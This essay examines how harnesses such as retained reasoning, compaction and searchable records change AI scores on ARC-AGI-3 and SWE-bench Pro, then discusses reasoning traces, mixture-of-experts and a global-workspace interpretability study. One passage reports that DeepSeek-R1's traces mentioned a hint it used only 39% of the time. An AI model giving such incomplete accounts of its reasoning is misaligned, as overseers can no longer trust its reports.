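OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its leaderboard score suggested. It also reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell which mattered more. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

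In September 2026, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. It calls the two set-ups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives scores and costs on the semi-private games.

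| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Adapter scored 36 to 81 points higher at every effort setting and also cost less at each one, so extra spending can't explain the improvement, though it could for many teams of agents. At maximum effort in the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

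Small differences in the table mean little because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than average several. In the Standard harness, Astra scored half as much at low reasoning effort as it did with none, but even that odd result might disappear in a second run.

Other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The column doesn't include the harness used, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 fits that model's Adapter score, not its Standard one. Comparing these figures with the single-digit scores from earlier in the year would therefore mix the effect of new models with that of a new harness.

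### Dividing the credit

Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort in the Standard harness and 98.6% at maximum effort in the Adapter. The two changes together added 63.4 points, which raises the question of how many points each contributed.

If we change the harness first, the score rises 61.5 points, from 35.2% to 96.7%, and raising the effort then adds only 1.9 points. If we raise the effort first, the score rises 27.5 points, from 35.2% to 62.7%, and changing the harness then adds 35.9 points.

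| Order of the changes | Points credited to the harness | Points credited to effort |
|---|---|---|
| Harness first | 61.5 | 1.9 |
| Effort first | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 48.7 | 14.7 |

The average is an example of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. It treats both factors alike, and the shares always add up to the total. This rule divides credit fairly, but it doesn't show how many points actually came from the harness.

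The harness doesn't add a fixed number of points that we could subtract from the score, because its effect depends on the model's reasoning effort. It adds 61.5 points without reasoning effort and 35.9 points at maximum effort. Similarly, a map helps someone looking for a railway station much more in an empty street than in a crowd of helpful people she can ask.

Astra's harness and its reasoning effort probably help in partly the same way. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can use more effort to work the game out again, which it wouldn't need to do if the harness had kept that reasoning. The test makes this overlap look larger than it is, because once the Adapter had brought the score to 96.7%, more effort could add at most 3.3 points. It might add many more on harder games.

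The split also depends on the starting effort level. If we start from low effort instead of none, the total gain is 81.1 points, with an average of 58.2 from the harness and 22.9 from effort. Anyone who publishes a single percentage for the harness should therefore also publish the four scores used to calculate it.

### The model's share

Neither share in this calculation measures the model's contribution, because Astra's weights were the same in all twelve runs and effort only changes how much it reasons. Even the 35.2% we started from came from a trained network playing games it had to figure out for itself. To measure the model's contribution, testers have to change the model and keep the harness and the games fixed.

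In the Standard harness on the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of 54.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the fair comparison, although many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% at high effort, compared with 54.8% for Astra at the same setting.

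TNW's headline, however, gives the harness too much credit. Astra in the Adapter at maximum effort scored 90.8 points higher than Sol in the Standard harness. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 54.9 of those points and the harness for 35.9. To calculate the split with the harness changed first, we would need Sol's score in the Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's similar settings added 25 points on the public games. If they added as much here, the harness would account for 25 points and the model for about 66. That estimate is rough, but the model accounts for more than half of the gain in either order.

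The comparison is rough because the two sets of games may not be equally hard. The March 2026 paper described the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy, as of November, describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3% against 7.8%), so which set is harder may depend on the model. The difference between a score on one set and a score on the other therefore can't be treated as an effect of the harness.

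### Did the Standard harness hide an ability?

Astra's scores may mean that the model could play these games all along and the Standard harness kept it from showing this. The Adapter contains no advice about the games. It only lets the model continue from its own earlier reasoning, and with it Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for. Human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. The Adapter also seems to be one of the background conditions that Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability allows.

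On the other reading, the ability belongs to the model and its memory together. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be stored outside them. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over hundreds of moves, and Astra did this much worse with a poorer memory. The Standard harness does let a model keep notes, and a model that took better notes might do well in it. Someone who shares Adams and Aizawa's objection to Otto's notebook would reply that a useful memory can be connected to a thinker without being part of it.

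These readings all fit every score in the table, so more runs would not settle which is right. They differ on whether memory is a normal condition for the model's work or a separate contributor. This difference doesn't matter when deciding whether to buy the product, because the buyer gets both the model and the memory.

The result helps the critic's argument about parts and wholes by showing that a judgment of a model can be badly wrong if the harness discards most of what the model has worked out. It gives much less support to the idea that intelligence comes from many members interacting, because the Adapter lets the same model pick up where it left off rather than adding a second mind.

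ARC Prize keeps both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies by giving them all the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Keeping both seems sensible, provided that people who quote a score also name the harness.

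An ability that now depends on a model plus its harness may later belong to the model alone. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas in harnesses will move into the products that companies sell as models. It gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers first added this by changing the prompt, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1.

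### Whose intelligence does a harness carry?

A harness can contain a lot of human thinking or almost none. ARC Prize has released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people recorded. It works like Block's table of stored conversations, so its score would not measure the ability of any model connected to it.

Instructions written for a particular task can have a similar but milder effect. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the board and carry out a good strategy. But ARC Prize attributes the success to a handcrafted strategy, so people had done some of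 the thinking, as they had when they gave a model the method for the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, but its example is less clear-cut. It involves two games, neither of which was among the three the researchers had been given. The harness carried over to one and failed completely on the other.

A model can also use notes written by another model. Agno, a company that sells software for agents, reports that Google's small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% alone and 96.42% after it received notes that GPT-5.6 had made. This is a company's claim about its own product. Still, following a good guide to a game is a useful ability, and it is different from working out the rules, so a model may play well from notes it could not have written.

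General memory, such as the Adapter provides, contains much less of other people's thinking, because the model fills it with its own. A general tool such as a programming language is slightly different because it does calculations that the model might get wrong, but its designers didn't know about these games, and the model still has to decide what to calculate. Noqta, a company blog, reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet draws the official line in roughly this place, accepting general settings that every customer can use and rejecting harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

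The model makes some of its most useful tools while it works. According to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, Ning and colleagues separate an agent into the model's own abilities, the infrastructure people supply, and the code the agent writes for itself. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the third. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, for example, the model can save memories, write reusable skills, start subagents and rewrite its own prompt. As a model does more of this, it makes less sense to credit human engineers with everything outside the weights.

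### A complete record and the tools to search it

Fox and colleagues tested how much a plain memory and some general tools can add. They started with an ordinary coding agent that could write and run programs and keep its own notes. PRO-LONG adds a file in which the harness records every board, action and result, without summarising or discarding anything. The agent searches this file with code. The prompt is only about 30 lines long, and there are no subagents.

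On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the record raised scores by an average of 18.0 points across three models. GPT-5.5's score, for example, rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The researchers then took tools away from GPT-5.5 but kept the record.

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Only read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for patterns of text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
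| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

When the agent had the record but could only read files, it scored 23.1%, about the same as it did with all the tools and no record. Adding Python raised the score the most. A record can run to over 300,000 lines, far more than the model can take in at once, so even a complete record is not much use to an agent that can't search it properly. To divide the credit between the record and the tools, we would also need the score of an agent with neither.

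The record helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. Without being told to model the game, the agent wrote a program that predicted how the blocks would move, then used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the record averaged 34.2%. On two games where the board shows nearly everything, both agents did well.

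ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path. When it discovered it could fight, it wrote another for combat, and later a third to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth compared predictions with what happened. People supplied Python and the record, but Astra wrote these programs after meeting the game, so the understanding of guards and patrols in them came from Astra.

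ARC Prize still describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no way to run code. That description is right for comparing models with people, but the tools matter less when comparing models that all have the same ones.

To check whether PRO-LONG's record helps only in these particular games, Fox and colleagues also tested it on NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death ends the episode. GPT-5.6 played five episodes in a row and kept the record from one to the next. Its best episode averaged 24.5% on a measure of progress, compared with 13.5% for the agent without the record. The advantage was small in the first episode, when there was nothing earlier to remember. This is good evidence that the record is generally useful, at least in games.

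Harnesses with far more human design did not do much better. WorldModeler gives its agent ready-made programs, two subagents, and a prompt of about 600 lines with instructions to write a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, about four points more than PRO-LONG, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. Arcgentica is closer to a society of mind, with a coordinator and four subagents (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver) that share a database of findings. With Claude Opus 4.6 it scored 39.0%, while PRO-LONG's single agent scored 42.4%. Differences this small could be luck, especially as Arcgentica's score comes from one run per game, but they are no evidence that dividing the work among specialists was better than letting one agent search a good record.

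PRO-LONG's most impressive figure, reported by Fox and colleagues, is 97.4% for Claude Fable 5 with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. This counts the better of two runs on many of the games, and the score for a single run was 94.6%. The difference can be much larger for weaker models. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in single runs and 60.1% when the researchers counted the best of five. The public games were also online before two of the tested models came out, so those models may have seen material about them in training.

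### The claim of 99.95%

The boldest claim for a harness comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16%, and concludes that a great deal of intelligence goes unused without a harness.

The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The official 30.16% comes from the semi-private set. Strands Agents mentions 734 programs that the agent wrote "across 25 games", which is the size of the public set. *Schema* (2026), which describes another harness for these games, notes that ARC Prize does not release the other two sets for general academic use. The gap of nearly 70 points therefore combines the effect of the harness with any difference between the sets. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard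 because it can't rule out that a designer used those games while building the harness.

The post describes the harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products every day. But the code in the post refers to PRO-LONG in its functions and comments, and keeps the same kind of record. PRO-LONG is a general memory, but Fox and colleagues developed and tested it with ARC-AGI-3 as a main target, so the harness is not simply an ordinary product that happened to do well.

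The content of the prompts matters most for deciding whose intelligence the score reflects. The printed code includes one reminder, which tells the agent to write its next actions to a file if it has forgotten to and contains no information about the games. The main instructions come from a separate function, and the post doesn't print their wording. Opus 5 deserves most of the credit for working out the games if these instructions only explain the controls and the record, but the people who wrote them deserve some of it if they include strategies. Strands Agents has published its code, so an independent tester could check the instructions, replace any advice with neutral wording and run the harness again.

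The claim is believable. Fable 5 scored 94.6% in PRO-LONG, and TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia also enabled Opus 5 to complete every level. But a company's report of a near-perfect score on public games is evidence that its harness works on those games, and doesn't show how much of the 70 points a buyer would gain on a new task.

### The same problem in programming

Harnesses also change scores on more ordinary work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. In a standard harness called SEAL, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the same model scored 55.4%. Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six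 models in SEAL. The paper takes these scores from a leaderboard by the company Morph.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. They limit this claim to models of similar ability, and the claim depends heavily on that limit, because if six models are nearly equal, almost anything else will matter more than the choice between them. The model mattered more than the harness in the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

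The choice of harness can change which model comes first. When testers added a single search subagent to otherwise identical software, MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped ranks on SWE-bench Pro, although the subagent added only about two points. Developers also increasingly train a model and its harness to fit each other. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trains its Codex models on long programming sessions that match how its Codex product works. A standard harness may therefore disadvantage some models more than others, but letting each company use its own makes it hard to tell what the model contributed.

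OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If no agent can pass a broken task, Opus 4.5's two scores mean it solved about 66% and 79% of the sound ones. If some faulty tests accept wrong programs, its real success rates would be lower. These faults cast more doubt on each score than on the gap between the two, because Opus 4.5 attempted the same tasks with both harnesses.

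Zhang and colleagues recommend either testing every model in one published harness or testing several models in several harnesses and reporting all the combinations. The first method is cheaper, but its ranking may hold only for that harness. The developers of the railway chatbot could use the second on a small scale by giving two models the same few hundred questions, with and without the timetable search, and comparing the four scores. If the cheaper model with the search finds the right train as often as the expensive one does, they have no reason to pay for the expensive one, even if it is far better at guessing timetables from memory.

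## Look for the society inside a single model

A developer who tests two models with and without a timetable search treats each model as a single part. But training may have built interacting parts into the model, so that one long reply already contains a society. If so, people who credit the intelligence to the model alone and people who credit it to groups would both have to accept that a single model can work like a group.

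Evans and colleagues raised the idea in their essay. The main evidence for it comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the essay. It argues that reasoning models do well partly because the reasoning they write out before answering resembles a conversation among people with different views.

### Arguments in a reasoning trace

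The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. R1 is closely related to DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, neither of which received the same training in long reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read every reasoning trace and counted questions followed by answers, shifts to a different approach, conflicts between views, and reconciliations of those views.

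The researchers compared models on the same problems and adjusted for trace length, since any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer trace. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each behaviour appeared in the reasoning model's traces than in the related model's.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
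| Conflict of perspectives | not given | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* quotes a summary in which the researchers describe rates as "hundreds to thousands of percent higher". This is compatible with counting the increase in percentage points, because a behaviour that goes from 1% to 20% of traces has risen by 19 percentage points, which is a 1,900% increase.

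In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself partway through its reasoning: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3 went straight to a wrong answer, which it called "a reasonable estimate". When rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", DeepSeek-R1 tried adding "deep-seated", then noted that this idea wasn't in the original. Gemini found seven voices in that trace, including one that produced ideas and one that protected the original meaning.

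Model size does not explain the difference, because ordinary models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights showed little of this behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 showed more of it on hard problems, such as graduate-level science, than on simple logic. When Gemini filled in a personality questionnaire for each voice, R1's voices differed from one another more than V3's did in agreeableness and neuroticism, but less in conscientiousness.

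### Several voices or several parts

Gemini's labels deserve some confidence. To check them, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It matched 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check couldn't show whether Gemini also reports several speakers when one person argues with herself. Under the study's definitions, a student who writes "Wait, that can't be right" beside her own arithmetic has expressed a conflict of perspectives. A useful control would be to give Gemini worked solutions by single authors and see how many voices it reports.

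Even a real exchange of views in the text doesn't have to come from separate parts of the model. All the voices use the same weights, and each can draw on what the others have written. They are therefore less independent than copies that answer separately and vote, so the benefit can't be the one Condorcet described, which depends on independent votes. The voices also aren't agents in Minsky's sense, because the whole model produces each one. Keeling and Street's rule about role-playing games suggests counting the voices as separate minds only if that predicts the text better than treating them as one model's output.

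Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Either way, the finding weakens the claim that a reply is a mindless part, because a reply that contains a proposed answer, an objection and a correction already does much of what people build a team to do.

### Making a model more surprised

Comparing traces can't show that the conversational style causes better answers, so the researchers also intervened inside a model. They used an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of patterns, they chose a pattern that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers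 to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32.

Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more frequent. This is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, at least in a small model playing one game.

It is less clear that conversation produced the gain. A randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about 4 points more than a randomly chosen pattern of another kind, so much of the 27.7-point gain seems specific to the surprise pattern. Strengthening that pattern may simply make the model check its work more, since the model then compared its result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle.

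Strengthening the pattern added about 1.1 conflicts of perspective to each trace and doubled accuracy. Suppressing it removed about 1.3 conflicts, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. If conflict caused most of the gain, we would expect removing it to hurt accuracy about as much as adding it helped, so this result also casts doubt on that explanation.

### Rewarding only right answers

Kim, Lai and colleagues also tested whether conversational behaviour appears when nobody asks for it. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not been trained as an assistant, and trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the right answer and one tenth on the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%.

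Questions and conflicts became more common during training, although the reward didn't count them. By step 120, the model was writing "we", as in "we can try using negative numbers". But shifts of perspective became less frequent after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them, and reconciliation hardly increased. The experiment shows that rewarding right answers can encourage argumentative text, but it doesn't show that the model needed such text to improve. People argue and correct themselves in much of the text that models learn from, so the model could probably write this way from the start.

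Another experiment tried to isolate the effect of conversation. Before the reinforcement learning, some copies were trained on dialogues between characters, and others on monologues about the same problems with the same right answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen copies trained on dialogues got 38% of puzzles right, compared with 28% for those trained on monologues. With Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The advantage may not always last, because a Qwen copy trained on neither eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

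The researchers' example monologue moves steadily toward its answer, whereas characters in a dialogue have a reason to object and start again. The copies may therefore have benefited from seeing mistakes and corrections, whether or not two characters were involved. Monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would make a fairer comparison.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, was rewarded for its answers and format, regardless of the content of its traces. Researchers rarely test directly whether traces are valid, because ordinary prose can't be checked mechanically. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested one aspect of this by adding hints to questions. When DeepSeek-R1 used a hint to choose its answer, its trace mentioned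 the hint only 39% of the time.

So seven voices in a trace do not show that seven processes ran inside the model. The words can still affect what follows, because each new token depends on the text before it. Once the model has written "Wait", a correction becomes a likely continuation. The steering experiment fits this modest explanation as well as it fits a society of thought.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* is listed at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but acceptance doesn't mean its results have been replicated. An independent team could learn more by removing the questions, the "we" and the changes of voice from the model's reasoning traces, keeping every check and correction, and seeing whether the model still finds the answer.

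### Experts that are not Minsky's agents

Some models have separate parts whose name suggests members of a society. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each have 671 billion weights but use only about 37 billion for any one token. In each of their 58 mixture-of-experts layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts. A single token therefore passes through 464 chosen experts, and the next token may use a different set.

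In one respect, these experts resemble Minsky's agents more than debating chatbots do, because each expert does only a simple calculation. But Minsky's agents have recognisable jobs and activate one another, whereas an expert cannot activate another expert. The router selects the experts, and the layer adds up their results.

The experts also rarely specialise in the way their name suggests. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found no obvious difference between the experts that handled biology papers and those that handled philosophy papers in the model Mixtral. The patterns they did find related more to form, such as indentation in code. Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject in another model, OLMoE, so specialisation depends partly on the model's design. Engineers use experts mainly to save computation, since a model can hold many weights without using them all for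 every token.

The comparisons by Kim, Lai and colleagues also show that the voices in a trace are not these experts. DeepSeek-V3 has the same arrangement of experts as R1, but its traces contain much less argument between voices. Such argument is common in the traces of QwQ-32B, which has no experts.

### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, looks for organisation in a model's internal activity instead of its text. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. In this theory, information becomes available for deliberate thought when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can use.

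The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even when it isn't about to say them. At each layer, a list of numbers, *h*, represents the model's activity at one token. They calculated how a tiny change in *h* would alter the activity in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

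The averaging separates the model's general disposition to produce a word from effects specific to one text. Combined with the model's vocabulary, *J* links each token to a pattern of activity, so the researchers can list the words the model is most disposed to produce at any point. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the activity that a few of these patterns can describe the J-space.

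When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

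In a workspace, many processes should be able to use the same piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match. They made 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer came first in 76 of them, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most of the failures occurred when the original concept had been faint before the swap.

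The workspace is small, with only about 25 patterns typically active at once, and these accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held about six of them at a time. Removing the most active patterns reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or judgments about the tone of a text.

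Another experiment separated the two kinds of task more clearly. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". The model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Removing the patterns also did less harm on school mathematics problems when the model could write out its working. This helps explain, without assuming any debate, why long traces are useful. The model can write down intermediate results when it can't hold them internally.

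These findings suggest that a single model has something like a place where members of a society could share information, but they do not identify any such members. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of clearly separate modules with specific functions. They also note that a model lacks the feedback loops the theory describes in the brain. Their lens can find only concepts with one-token names and can't show how those concepts relate to each other. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious in the way people are.

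Anthropic studied its own models, so outside scrutiny matters. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers beforehand, and the paper changed partly in response, so their commentary is well informed but not an independent replication. Anthropic has released code for the method, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

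### Training a model on its team's answers

If one model can contain some of what a team does, developers may be able to build it in deliberately. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions together, then trained each model on the team's answers. The improved models formed a new team, and the researchers ran the process three times. Most of the models had about 7 billion weights.

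Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by an average of 8.0% and the teams by 14.9%. In one group of general-purpose models that learned from debates, the best single model's math score rose from 81.7% to 84.3%. A user who runs one of these models without its team keeps the improvement it gained from collaboration during training and pays to run only one model.

But some of the improvement may have little to do with teamwork. On questions about tables of figures, three specialised models averaged 61.9% before training, while their debate team scored 42.5%. After learning from that team and its successors, the models averaged 72.5%. They can't simply have absorbed the first team's skill, because they already scored higher than it did. Extra practice on the team's answers, or a clearer way of setting out solutions, could explain part of the gain.

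Other results support the same conclusion. Models learned more from a router, which sent each question to one model, than from a debate in which all three took part. They also learned more when the researchers mixed the team's answers with those of the strongest member and the student itself. Feng and colleagues compare their method with three others, but those also use several models. Training each model on an equal number of its own answers would show how much the team contributed.

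### Can training absorb the harness?

This kind of transfer supports a broader argument that whatever a harness adds is temporary. Its defenders often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used much more computation later did better.

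The lesson implies that a harness's instructions about how to divide a task, which role to play and when to check an answer will become unnecessary as models learn to do these things themselves. Some evidence supports this. Models have already learned to do chain-of-thought reasoning without being prompted to. Elaborate harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 did little better than a plain record and some general tools, and teams of agents tend to add less as single agents improve.

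But Sutton's lesson does not count against every harness. He recommended learning and search as general methods, and a program that generates many answers and keeps those that pass a check is doing search. A harness also supplies much that better thinking won't replace, because it isn't advice about how to think.

Fresh information is the clearest case of something that training can't put into a model. A model can memorise last year's railway timetable, but its weights can't contain engineering works that the railway announced this morning. Training also can't replace tools that act on the world, since a model can't book a ticket without access to the booking system. Other tools are easier to absorb. A model can learn to do more arithmetic itself, although a calculator will probably still use less computation and be more reliable for long sums.

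Memory is less certain to stay outside the model. It has to stay there only while the weights are fixed, and developers may find a safe way to keep updating them with little compute. Even so, if a customer wants the company to delete her travel history, it is much easier to check that it's gone from a file than from billions of weights.

A model that reviews its own answers can repeat its mistakes, just as copies of a model can when they vote. A separate program that compares the chosen train with the official timetable protects against this. If developers replaced that program with the model's own review, they would lose this protection however good the model became.

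This reply is a strong case for building systems but a weaker one for locating intelligence in them, for the reason Adams and Aizawa gave about Otto's notebook. Whenever the railway's developers adopt a new model, they can find out which parts of their harness are temporary by removing one part at a time and asking the same few hundred questions again. The instruction to "think like an experienced ticket clerk" may add nothing, while without the timetable search the new model would still send people to the station for trains that don't run.
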